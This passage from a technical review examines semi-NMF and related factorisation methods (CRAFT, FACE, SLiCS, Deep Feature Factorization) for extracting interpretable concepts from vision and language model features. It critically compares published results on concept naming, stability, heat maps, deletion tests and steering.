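The lowest achievable error never rises when k increases, because an extra concept can stay unused. The error alone therefore cannot determine k. Looking for a bend in the curve of error against k doesn't help much either. The curve closely follows the SVD's, because semi-NMF needs at most one more component than the SVD to reach the same error. A bend shows roughly how many dimensions the features occupy, but a model could represent many more concepts than that.

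Published choices of k, the number of concepts, depend on the purpose. Parekh and colleagues use 20 for each word, while Shafran and colleagues use 100 to 400 for a whole text collection. In most of the layers Shafran and colleagues examined, directions found with a larger k separated sentences about a concept more clearly from neutral ones, but in layer 12 of Gemma 2 the separation scores fell.

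They also applied semi-NMF repeatedly, each time factorising the previous directions with a smaller k. In sentences about units of time, the concepts for single weekdays first merged into groups such as the middle and the end of the week, and then into a general concept of days. If concepts form a hierarchy like this, k sets the level of detail and no single value is correct. An analyst could try several values and report which concepts persist.

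Khalafyan and colleagues propose a more formal rule for ordinary NMF. They treat pixel brightness as a probability. They then choose the smallest k at which every pixel of every image is relatively brighter in one concept than in the image, and relatively darker in another. This gave 14 concepts for Swimmer, 26 for Olivetti (400 photographs of 40 faces) and 30 for UTKFace, a larger collection of faces. Ten random starts gave the same estimates, and the UTKFace estimate agreed across samples of 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 images. Inverting 5% of the pixels raised the UTKFace estimate from 30 to 46, but allowing the condition to fail for one pixel in 100,000 lowered it to 28.

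The rule requires non-negative data and a non-negative dictionary, since probabilities can't be negative, so it does not apply to signed features. Khalafyan and colleagues tested it on raw pixels. One can still use their idea of looking for a range of k in which the concepts stay the same from one start to the next.

### Do different starts find the same concepts?

Khalafyan and colleagues report that the concepts were stable across random starts and under noise when k was near their estimate. Ding and colleagues found very similar factors and identical cluster assignments in repeated runs of NMF, but they do not measure how similar the factors were. Both results come from ordinary NMF on data other than network features.

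Measurements on a vision model's features are less reassuring. When Nelson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on DINOv2 features, the runs often gave different active concepts for the same patch. Each autoencoder had 4,096 directions, though, and a semi-NMF with 20 may well behave differently. Shafran and colleagues' comparison of starting points for semi-NMF does not settle whether it does, because they measured only how well the directions performed.

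To test stability, an analyst can scale all directions to length 1, pair each direction from one run with its closest counterpart in another, and compare both the directions and their activations. The running example shows why both comparisons are necessary. The dictionaries (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −10), (1, 10) give the same reconstruction, and each matched pair has a cosine similarity of 0.77. Over the three images, the activations of the two grass directions have a correlation of 0.98, but those of the two stripes directions have a correlation of −0.69, because the second dictionary gives the stripes-only image a lower "stripes" activation than the grass-only image. Three images are too few for a meaningful correlation, but similar directions can also have conflicting activations in a large collection.

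Agreement between runs is also easy to produce artificially. Starting from an SVD involves no random numbers, so every run on the same data returns the same concepts, even if many other dictionaries fit equally well. Repeating the factorisation on different random halves of the images is a stricter test because it varies the data as well as the start.

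## What concepts does the method find in image features?

The factorisation produces k unnamed columns of activations, which the analyst names by looking at images. This is usually quick. Parekh and colleagues display the five images with the highest activations for each concept, and in one experiment Collins and colleagues looked at five images out of about 140 to name the concepts.

Five images can mislead because they may have several things in common. Five black dogs on grass could be the top images for dogs, black fur or lawns. Kondapaneni and colleagues offer a partial remedy, designed for comparing two models. They use one model's features to predict how strongly each patch activates a concept found in the other. They then show the patches where the prediction is much too high or much too low, leaving out the concept's ten strongest patches and showing at most one patch per image.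 An analyst with a single model can adapt the idea by also looking at images from the middle and bottom of the column. If the images with zero activation include black dogs in snow, the concept is probably not black fur.

### Heat maps of object parts

Reshaping a column of U, the matrix of patch activations, into heat maps shows where a concept appears. In Deep Feature Factorization, Collins and colleagues enlarge each map to the size of the photograph by blending neighbouring values. Their method uses ordinary NMF, so their experiments did not test signed directions, but the reshaping works the same way in semi-NMF because it involves only U.

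The experiments used features from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, for small sets of photographs, each set showing one subject. In photographs of a gymnast, a single concept covered most of her body. With two concepts, one covered her midsection and the other her limbs. A third concept separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The concepts divided photographs of the Taj Mahal into the dome, the towers and the main building, although the Taj Mahal is not one of the classes VGG-19 learned to recognise.

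To score the heat maps against hand-drawn outlines, Collins and colleagues kept roughly the top quarter of each concept's values as a mask. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by the area they cover together. With three concepts, the gymnast's IoU scores were 38% for the torso and waist, 22% for the arms and head, and 33% for the legs.

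These scores are hard to interpret. The fixed threshold limits the scores for small parts, since a part that fills 5% of the images cannot score above 20% when the mask fills 25%. But the labelling inflates the scores, because Collins and colleagues chose labels such as "arms and head" after seeing each concept's mask, and included every part that the mask covered by more than half.

A second dataset, PASCAL-Parts, allows a comparison between Deep Feature Factorization and a supervised model that learned from outlined parts. For cow heads, the IoU was 40.5% for Deep Feature Factorization and 41.6% for the supervised model. For horse heads, it was 28.9% and 47.2%. In photographs of motorbikes, two of the three concepts matched "wheel". The heat maps showed that one covered the tops of the wheels and the other the bottoms, which the outlines did not distinguish. With four concepts, one located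 people, who appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs.

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information in every layer, so a high activation at one patch of a heat map is weaker evidence that the concept is visible there.

### Twenty concepts for the word "dog"

Parekh and colleagues ran an early, detailed test of semi-NMF on a model that processes images. They mainly study DePALM, a captioning model in which a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder turns an image into features, a small connector compresses these into ten vectors, and the language model OPT-6.7B writes the caption. Training on captioned images updates only the connector and leaves the encoder and language model frozen.

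For the word "dog", the researchers select photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five human captions each. They keep those where both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word. For each photograph, they record the language model's residual stream at the position where it predicts "dog", in layer 31 of 32. This gives 3,693 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which they factorise into 20 concepts with a sparsity penalty. They repeat this process to build a separate dictionary for each other word.

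The features therefore describe the word that the language model is about to write, and are not the output of the image encoder. They can depend on the caption so far as well as on the photograph, so if the caption already reads "a small black", that text may affect the vector for "dog".

Parekh and colleagues name a direction by taking the 15 words that the model's output layer makes most probable and dropping any that are not English, are too common to be informative or have fewer than three letters. This works only near the end of the network. In early layers, the words fit a concept's top images no better than random words, and the fit began to improve noticeably around layers 20 to 25. The top images of different concepts were already fairly distinct before that, so a direction whose words make no sense can still have a clear visual meaning.

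The concepts for "dog" include black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, small or puppy-like dogs, dogs playing or running, herds, and dogs together with cats. Hot dogs, which look nothing like the animal, have a separate concept because the dictionary describes uses of a word. Parekh and colleagues chose these eight of the 20 concepts for their main illustration, so the list may give too favourable an impression, but they show the full set in an appendix.

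### How well do the words fit new photographs?

For each test photograph, Parekh and colleagues find the most active concept and compare its words with the photograph. They mainly use CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the words. One baseline, called Simple, uses the longest vectors in the training data as its dictionary and assigns each test photograph to the nearest one. The table gives average CLIPScores, with random words and human captions included for comparison.

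| Word | Random words | Simple | PCA | K-means | Semi-NMF | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.509 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.736 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.554 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.727 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.798 |
| Average of 30 other words | 0.516 | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.763 |

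Semi-NMF's words clearly fit the photographs better than random words do. For "dog" and "cat", the score is about a third of the way from random words to human captions, and for "bus" and "train" it is more than halfway.

Semi-NMF's scores are much closer to those of the simpler methods. It scored significantly higher than Simple for "dog" and "cat" and significantly lower for "bus", while the difference for "train" could easily be due to chance. Of these four words, only "cat" showed a significant difference between semi-NMF and K-means, and K-means did slightly better on average over the 30 other words. On this measure, there is no good reason to prefer semi-NMF to clustering.

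The argument for semi-NMF depends on a second measure, the overlap between concepts. This is the average share of a concept's words that another concept in the dictionary also has, so lower is better.

| Word | Semi-NMF | K-means | Simple | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8.6% | 50.1% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Bus | 17.7% | 48.7% | 62.2% | 0.2% |
| Train | 10.7% | 36.7% | 61.9% | 1.5% |
| Cat | 14.6% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
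| Average of 30 other words | 15.6% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 5.0% |

For "dog", a typical K-means concept shares half of its words with any given other concept. This is probably because each centroid is an average of "dog" vectors and keeps what they all share, so most centroids decode to similar words. Semi-NMF can put the shared part into one or two directions and use the others for differences. Over the 30 other words, its concepts overlapped about a third as much as those of K-means, at almost the same CLIPScore, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a varied list of concepts.

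PCA's near-zero overlap is less impressive than it looks because the software that Parekh and colleagues used subtracts the average vector before computing the components, which removes the part that all "dog" vectors share. However, their way of interpreting the concepts puts PCA at a disadvantage. They pick the concept with the largest activation in absolute value but decode only the positive end of its direction. A photograph at the negative end therefore gets words that describe the opposite end, which may account for some of PCA's low CLIPScores. Semi-NMF avoids this problem because it has no negative activations.

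### What the scores miss

A broad concept can have a high CLIPScore, because the word "dog" fits every photograph of a dog, and meaningless concepts can have low overlap, because two lists of random words rarely share any. A dictionary with both a high CLIPScore and low overlap must have varied words that suit the photographs, but one direction can still represent several unrelated things.

Both measures also miss much of what semi-NMF does. The CLIPScores in the table use only the most active concept, so they do not test whether semi-NMF describes a photograph better by combining several. They also do not measure how much of the features the dictionary fails to capture. Parekh and colleagues chose 20 concepts because this was generally the smallest number that at least halved the squared error compared with using no concepts, so the 20 concepts may leave up to about half of the features'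 sum of squares unexplained.

A small test with human labels is more informative about single directions. Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 test photographs for four things they had already recognised in the "dog" dictionary. They counted a concept as active in a photograph if its activation exceeded half of its maximum over the test photographs, then checked how many of the photographs where it was active showed the corresponding thing.

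| Concept | Share of active photographs that show it |
|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% |
| Black dog | 93.3% |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% |
| Bulldog | 50% |

The bulldog concept was also active for toy dogs, which already appeared among its top images. The brown-dog concept was sometimes active for dark dogs, which did not appear among its top images, so five images can be too few to name a concept accurately. The test does not count photographs that a concept missed, so a concept that was active for only one of 20 hot dog photographs would also score 100%. Parekh and colleagues suggest that distinct and prominent things get their own directions while rarer ones share directions, but four hand-picked concepts are too few to establish this.

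### Do these concepts come from the image encoder?

Parekh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other encoders in place of CLIP's, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to fill in hidden patches. The CLIPScores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602, compared with 0.610 for the CLIP encoder, and many of the concepts were similar. CLIPScore therefore does not simply favour models with a CLIP encoder. The similarity also suggests, as they point out, that the language model largely determines how the concepts are organised. The results are therefore weak evidence about the geometry of any one encoder's features.

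They also factorised vectors from the image positions inside the language model, using 1,752 photographs for which one of these positions already decoded to "dog". Six of the 20 concepts resembled ones from the original dictionary. The image positions come before the caption and cannot draw on it, so its wording cannot explain these six. The vectors still come from layer 31 of the language model, and the comparison relies on judging resemblance by eye.

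The results were similar on LLaVA, an open model whose language model was also trained on images. Semi-NMF scored higher than Simple for "dog" (0.595 against 0.567) and slightly higher for "train", but lower for "bus" and marginally lower for "cat". Its overlap ranged from 8.7 to 16.6% across the four words, compared with 38.2 to 55.4% for K-means.

LLaVA keeps a separate vector for each of 576 image patches, so Parekh and colleagues could also make heat maps. Their dictionary comes from word vectors, so they have no column of patch activations to reshape. They instead take the dot product of a concept direction with each patch's vector. This takes little compute, but the result can differ from the concept's activation. Suppose two concept directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a patch has the features (2, 2). The patch is exactly two units of the second concept and none of the first, yet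 its dot product with the first direction is 2. A heat map of dot products can therefore highlight a concept whose activation non-negative least squares would set to zero.

### Concepts with labels in CLIP and DINOv2

In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) work on the encoder's output and describe their problem as semi-NMF. They justify the non-negative activations on the grounds that CLIP's similarity measure counts embeddings pointing in opposite directions as dissimilar, so a negative activation for "animal" should not count as containing an animal.

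SLiCS differs from plain semi-NMF mainly in using labels. Each label, such as "animal" or "vehicle", gets its own group of directions. During training, all activations in the "animal" group must be zero for any photograph without that label. The group names are therefore an input to the method, which can find only the directions within each group.

The labels in SLiCS also remove some of the freedom that plain semi-NMF has. Widening the cone would normally give every image a little of every concept, but in SLiCS a photograph labelled "vehicle" and not "animal" must have zero animal activation. This rules out many ways of mixing directions from different groups. Directions within a group can still spread apart without changing the fit, so the individual directions remain less certain than the group as a whole.

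To update a direction, Li and colleagues subtract the contributions of all the other directions from the photographs in which it is active, then take the first SVD component of what remains. The SVD does not determine this component's sign, so they choose the sign for which the positive weights have the larger sum of squares and set the negative weights to zero. They prove that this choice gives the lower error of the two signs, although a different direction could give an even lower one.

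The "animal" group gives some evidence that the method can discover concepts absent from the training labels. With five directions, photographs of dogs and birds mostly formed separate clusters, although both were labelled only as "animal" in training. With 20 directions, the clusters were less distinct. Individual directions did not always match one kind of animal. When Li and colleagues used two directions to generate images, one produced dogs and the other produced striped, brightly coloured animals that resembled both cats and spiders.

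The main test of SLiCS is image search. The user supplies a photograph and names one of the labels it contains. SLiCS finds the closest point to the photograph's embedding in that label's cone and searches for images whose embeddings are similar to this point. One baseline searches with the whole embedding, and another uses SLiCS's starting directions, which come from a separate SVD of each label's photographs. The scores are mean average precision over the first 20 results, where 1 is perfect. If the photograph contains an animal, for example, a result counts as correct in the broad task if it contains any animal, and in the fine task only if it contains the same kind of animal.

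| Embeddings and dataset | Task | Whole embedding | SVD start | SLiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, MIRFlickr25K | Broad | 0.728 | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, MIRFlickr25K | Fine | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, COCO | Broad | 0.791 | 0.905 | 0.929 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, COCO | Fine | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.742 |
| DINOv2, MIRFlickr25K | Broad | 0.726 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| DINOv2, MIRFlickr25K | Fine | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.758 |
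| DINOv2, COCO | Broad | 0.793 | 0.909 | 0.984 |
| DINOv2, COCO | Fine | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.785 |

SLiCS beats the whole embedding in every row, but the whole-embedding search is not given the label the user cares about. In the broad task, the SVD initialisation alone achieves about 60 to 90% of the improvement. Training adds more in the fine task on COCO, where it accounts for nearly all of the gain with CLIP and about two thirds with DINOv2. Li and colleagues do not train the same dictionary with signed activations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sign constraint.

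The SVD initialisation did better than the trained dictionary in three of four comparisons on TiTok, a model that compresses images into short codes. Li and colleagues conclude that non-negative activations may not be necessary for embeddings of this kind.

The method also has a version that needs no human labels for the photographs. It uses CLIP to compare each photograph with the name of every concept, and treats the two best matches as the photograph's labels. The user still has to supply the list of concepts. On COCO with CLIP ViT-B/32, this version scored 0.871 in the broad task but only 0.672 in the fine task, practically the same as searching with the whole embedding.

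Because CLIP places images and text in a shared space, words can also describe a group without a language model. From 10,000 common words, Li and colleagues choose the five whose text embeddings can be reconstructed most accurately from the group's directions. With human labels, the "animal" group gave "dogs", "pups", "horses", "cows" and "puppies". With CLIP's labels, the "appliance" group gave "aircraft", "toilet", "plane", "landed" and "locomotive". Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP had mislabelled photographs taken inside aeroplanes. The words are a useful check because the group's label alone would not reveal such a mistake.

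### Vision encoders without labels

Semi-NMF can also run on a vision encoder's features without labelled concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues apply it to four vision transformers (ViT-S, ViT-L, DINO and a masked autoencoder), one class at a time. In their introductory example, one concept is the tail of a blue jay and another is the sky behind the bird. A second model's features predict the sky activations well but the tail activations poorly.

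They test whether a linear regression that favours few features can predict the concept's activations from the other model's features, rather than looking for a matching column in that model's dictionary. This is sensible because many dictionaries fit equally well, so a concept could be missing from one dictionary even though the model's features contain it. They also predict each concept from its own model's features as a baseline.

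*CPG-PAD* (2026) uses semi-NMF in a system that detects attempts to fool face recognition with, for example, a printed photograph. The system cuts patches from real and fake images, averages CLIP's features over each patch and factorises the result. Averaging discards a concept's position within the patch. The paper justifies semi-NMF by the mixed signs of CLIP's features, which is a good reason. It also cites the method's tendency to find parts, but this is a weaker reason because even ordinary NMF does not reliably find them.

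Barez and colleagues report that semi-NMF was competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. For vision encoders in particular, a hand-labelled test like the one for "dog" would be valuable, preferably with randomly chosen concepts and a count of the images that each concept misses.

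## Do the concepts reflect what the model uses?

A hand label or a CLIPScore can show that a concept's name fits, but the model's output may not depend on that concept. For example, a dictionary for dog photographs might contain an accurate "lawn" concept even if lawns don't affect the classifier's decision. A factorisation can support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the directions together rebuild the features, a person can name what activates each direction, and the model's output changes when a concept becomes stronger or weaker.

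### A small error can remove what the classifier needs

The squared error weights all features equally, but the later layers of the network can depend on some features much more than others. Suppose a classifier separates huskies from wolves by the third feature, which is 0.1 for huskies and −0.1 for wolves, and multiplies it by 50 to get the husky score. A husky with the features (2, 0, 0.1) scores 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. A dictionary that leaves out the third feature reconstructs the image as (2, 0, 0). The squared error is only 0.01, or 0.25% of the image's sum of squares, but the probability of "husky" drops to 50%. Conversely, a large error doesn't affect the prediction if it lies in directions that the later layers don't use.

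In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found this problem in real networks. They took images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt their features from a dictionary, and passed the result through the network's last layer. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy on the "Train" class fell from 100% to 40%.

They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new predictions, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On ImageNet, ICE, an earlier method that applies NMF to grid positions, reconstructed the features better than CRAFT (an error of 0.296 against 0.451) but preserved the predictions less well (a KL divergence of 0.359 against 0.240).

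### Removing one concept

Passing UWᵀ through the later layers tests the dictionary as a whole. To test a single concept, an analyst sets its activations to zero, rebuilds the features and measures how much the output changes. A deletion curve shows how the output changes as concepts are removed in turn, starting with the most important. An insertion curve starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order.

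With a signed dictionary, the result of deleting a concept can depend on which of many equally good factorisations the algorithm finds. Image 1 of the running example has features (2, −2). Suppose the later layers use only the second feature. With the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1), the activations are (2, 0), so deleting grass changes nothing. With (1, −10) and (1, 10), the activations are (1.1, 0.9), and deleting grass moves the second feature from −2 to −11. Both dictionaries reconstruct these features exactly and therefore give identical predictions from UWᵀ, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses grass.

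Ordinary NMF limits this effect. Its contributions are never negative, so deleting a concept can only lower a feature, and never below zero. For semi-NMF, it seems wise to repeat deletion tests with dictionaries from several runs, and to distrust any concept whose removal produces features far from those of real images.

### How CRAFT measures importance

CRAFT applies ordinary NMF to image crops, with 25 concepts per class in all its experiments. Most of the experiments use ResNet50V2, an ImageNet classifier. Fel and colleagues score each concept by varying its strength at random. They draw a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each concept, scale the activations accordingly, rebuild the features and record the output Y. The score is the total Sobol index, a standard measure from sensitivity analysis:

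Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mⱼ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance of Y when only concept j's multiplier changes, averaged over many settings of the others. If Y were 3M₁ + M₂, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. If Y were M₁M₂, each index would be 4/7, and they would add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both concepts.

The index measures the size of an effect but not its sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as highly as one that raises it. The ambiguity of signed dictionaries also affects the index. In the grass example, stripes and grass score 1 and 0 with the first dictionary but 0.60 and 0.40 with the second.

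Fel and colleagues compare this score with that of TCAV, an older method based on the gradient of the output along a concept's direction. On 100,000 ImageNet images, repeated with five random seeds, ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper deletion and insertion curves. The advantage also held for concepts from principal component analysis and two other factorisations. This is good evidence for the importance score but weaker evidence for the dictionary, since both rankings use the same concepts. Different concepts can also produce similar curves, so the low variation between runs is weaker evidence of stability than Fel and colleagues take it to be.

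For a network with random weights, CRAFT produced "chain saw" concepts that mostly reflected colour, whereas the trained network's concepts included the engine, the saw blade and a human head. The concepts therefore depend on what the network has learned, although this does not show that each one affects the network's decisions.

### Locating and splitting concepts

CRAFT averages each crop's features over the grid, which leaves no column of patch activations to reshape into a heat map. Fel and colleagues instead calculate how each pixel affects a concept's activation. This is awkward because the activation is the solution of a non-negative least-squares problem, with no single formula to differentiate. They differentiate the conditions that the solution must satisfy. With a fixed dictionary, concepts at zero generally stay there under a tiny change in the features, while the active ones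 change as in ordinary least squares:

change in u_S = (W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹W_Sᵀ × change in the features,

where S is the set of active concepts. Ordinary back-propagation then carries the result to the pixels. A simpler option is to cover parts of the image and solve the least-squares problem again each time. Neither approach requires a non-negative W.

In one example, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts are "dirt", on the ground, and "ski pants", on the astronaut's trousers. Dirt is common in ImageNet's photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to shovel snow. This is a plausible explanation of the mistake, and a heat map for the whole prediction would not have provided it.

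CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to name. Late layers tend to merge different things from the same class, so Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the highest activations for the concept and factorise those crops' features from an earlier layer.

They tested the resulting sub-concepts on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to pick the one from a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The others scored 61.1% and 67.0% (p = 0.043). In a second task, about three quarters of choices placed a crop with its sub-concept rather than the broader concept. That result is less surprising, since a narrower group will usually contain more similar images. These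 experiments show that people find the groups of crops coherent, but the experiments do not involve the classifier's output.

### Can people predict the classifier?

Another experiment comes closer to testing what the model uses. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for new images without help. Each person completed three sessions, each with five training and seven test images. If an explanation reveals what drives the predictions, people who have seen it should predict them better.

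The utility score is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations. The comparison includes attribution methods, which highlight influential pixels without naming concepts, and ACE, which clusters image segments into concepts.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
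| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Participants had to discover a bias in the husky and wolf classifier. CRAFT raised their average accuracy from 61.6% to 94.5%. The heat maps contributed to this gain, since accuracy was lower without them.

On the leaves task, which is too difficult for untrained people to do by eye, accuracy was 86.1% with CRAFT, 85.0% with the best attribution method and 75.2% without explanations. With 32 people answering 21 questions each, sampling error is more than one percentage point, so CRAFT's lead over attribution is too small to rely on.

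The fox task used cases where the classifier fails in complex ways. People who saw CRAFT's explanations were 52.2% accurate, close to guessing and below the 59.9% accuracy of people who saw no explanations. No method beat that baseline.

The groups for the three concept methods were small, with 22 to 32 people each. Fel and colleagues give participant numbers only for these methods, so the other results probably come from the earlier study whose design they followed. They also report 84 participants for huskies and wolves, but the groups add up to 76. The experiment supports CRAFT as a complete system for one biased classifier, but it does not separate the contribution of NMF from those of the importance scores and heat maps.

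### Fitting the predictions as well as the features

FACE adds the predictions to the objective:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p, q), subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here p is the class probabilities for the original features and q those for the rebuilt features. The weight λ sets how strongly a change in the predictions is penalised. The classifier stays fixed, and projected gradient descent updates U and W in turn.

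A mathematical result called Pinsker's inequality turns a small KL divergence into a bound on how far the probabilities can move:

Σ|p − q| ≤ √(2·KL).

The bound is loose at the values Bhusal and colleagues report. FACE's average KL divergence of 0.220 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet still allows about a third of the probability to move between classes. The divergence of 0.021 on CelebA, a set of face photographs with four classes in this experiment, allows about a tenth to move.

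The comparison of FACE with CRAFT covers ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and the four CelebA classes, with 25 concepts throughout. Higher scores in the table are better for both deletion and insertion. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls quickly as the top concepts are removed, and the insertion score is higher when accuracy recovers quickly as they are added back.

| Network and dataset | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE | Insertion, CRAFT | Insertion, FACE |
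|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.571 | 0.905 | 0.764 | 0.974 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.592 | 0.649 | 0.960 | 0.978 |

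FACE does better in every row, and its rebuilt features kept 100% accuracy on all the ImageNet and COCO classes tested with ResNet-34. Because FACE minimises KL divergence, its lower KL divergence is less informative than its deletion and insertion scores.

The extra term may not account for the whole improvement. FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six rows. CRAFT minimises only that error, so FACE could not have done better on it if both methods had solved their problems perfectly on the same data. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better solver or from differences in the data.

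The deletion and insertion scores also depend on λ. On ImageNet and COCO, a value of 10⁻⁵ already helped, while values of 1,000 or more sharply reduced the scores. On CelebA, the scores kept improving up to about 100,000.

A dictionary can also preserve predictions without showing which visible things produced them. For example, one direction could simply match the classifier's weights for "train", which would keep the class score intact. FACE's importance scores were more concentrated on a few concepts than CRAFT's in every row. This would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well with a classifier that does rely on a few things. Bhusal and colleagues ran no human study, so the effect on how well people can name the concepts is unknown. They also used only correctly classified images, whereas CRAFT includes the classifier's mistakes by design.

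The KL term does not require W to be non-negative, so dropping that constraint could make the same idea work for semi-NMF. Bhusal and colleagues limit FACE to convolutional networks and leave vision transformers for future work.

### Steering with a signed dictionary

The most direct causal tests of semi-NMF use language models. Shafran and colleagues factorise the values of neurons in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), using 100 to 400 concepts and constraining each direction to be sparse.

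The first test is whether a direction responds to its supposed concept. GPT-4o-mini describes the text that activates the direction most, then writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Each sentence is scored by the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the neuron values at any token. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average. A detection score above zero means the direction matches the fitting sentences better.

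More than 75% of the semi-NMF directions scored above zero across the layers and models, but this is a weak test because even a tiny difference is enough. The scores were generally comparable to or better than those of large public sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They were better than those of SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences with 100 directions. Shafran and colleagues had difficulty training SAEs on so little data, so the second comparison probably favours semi-NMF.

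In the steering experiment, Shafran and colleagues give the model the prompt "I think that" and amplify one direction while it generates text. They adjust the strength to reach seven target values of KL divergence between the normal and altered output, so that every method can change the output by the same amounts. They test both the direction and its negative, which makes 14 settings, and generate eight texts for each, or 112 per concept. GPT-4o-mini rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expresses the concept. Each direction's score is its best result over the 14 settings.

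Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every tested layer of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about a known concept. This is a strong result for a method that uses no concept labels. Steering in the early layers expressed the concepts fairly strongly but often made the text less fluent, which lowered the combined scores.

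Some details of the design limit what we can conclude from the ordering. In later layers, every method's concepts are described using the words that their directions make more or less likely, so the test partly checks whether a direction promotes words already known to respond to it. The test also tries the negative of each direction, but semi-NMF never subtracts a concept, so the experiment does not test the benefit of non-negative activations. The ratings seem reasonable, as they correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

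A smaller experiment on GPT-2 Large gives more specific causal evidence. Amplifying the neurons shared by the weekday concepts raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Because the scores are logarithmic, this multiplies a day's odds relative to an unaffected word by roughly 110 to 400. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered almost all the others. The exceptions were neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's score, and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's.

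These results have not been tested on image models. A comparable experiment could add a semi-NMF direction to a layer of a vision transformer and compare the resulting change in predictions with the change caused by other directions at the same KL divergence.

### Writing a concept and detecting it

Steering and detection can require different vectors for the same concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish an encoding direction, which adds a concept to the features, from a decoding direction, whose dot product with the features recovers the concept's strength. The columns of W are encoding directions, because the reconstruction adds them together.

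In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), a dot product with the first also responded to the second. The vector (1, −1) corrects this. An image with strengths u₁ and u₂ has the features (u₁ + u₂, u₂), whose dot product with (1, −1) is exactly u₁. This vector is therefore the right detector for the first concept, even though it points 45 degrees away from that concept's writing direction. In general, the detectors are the columns of

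W(WᵀW)⁻¹,

provided that the columns of W are linearly independent. A detector points the same way as its writing direction only if that direction is at right angles to all the others.

Activations must be non-negative, but the formula can give negative strengths for an image outside the cone. Setting those to zero changes the best values for the remaining concepts, so each set of active concepts has its own detectors, given by the same formula with only the active columns of W. Doumanoglou and colleagues count it as a disadvantage of NMF that each new image requires an optimisation instead of a dot product. Parekh and colleagues solve an optimisation of this kind for every image, whereas Shafran and colleagues' detection score compares the writing direction directly with the neuron values. A low score could therefore mean that the direction overlaps with other concepts, even if its activations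 in U are accurate.

The two directions can differ even when there is only one concept. Suppose the first feature is the concept's strength plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The concept changes the features along (1, 0), but the best detector is (1, −1), because subtracting the second feature cancels the noise. The detector's −1 does not mean that the concept lowers the second feature. A linear classifier trained to recognise the concept would find roughly (1, −1), while the difference between average features with and without the concept would be close to (1, 0).

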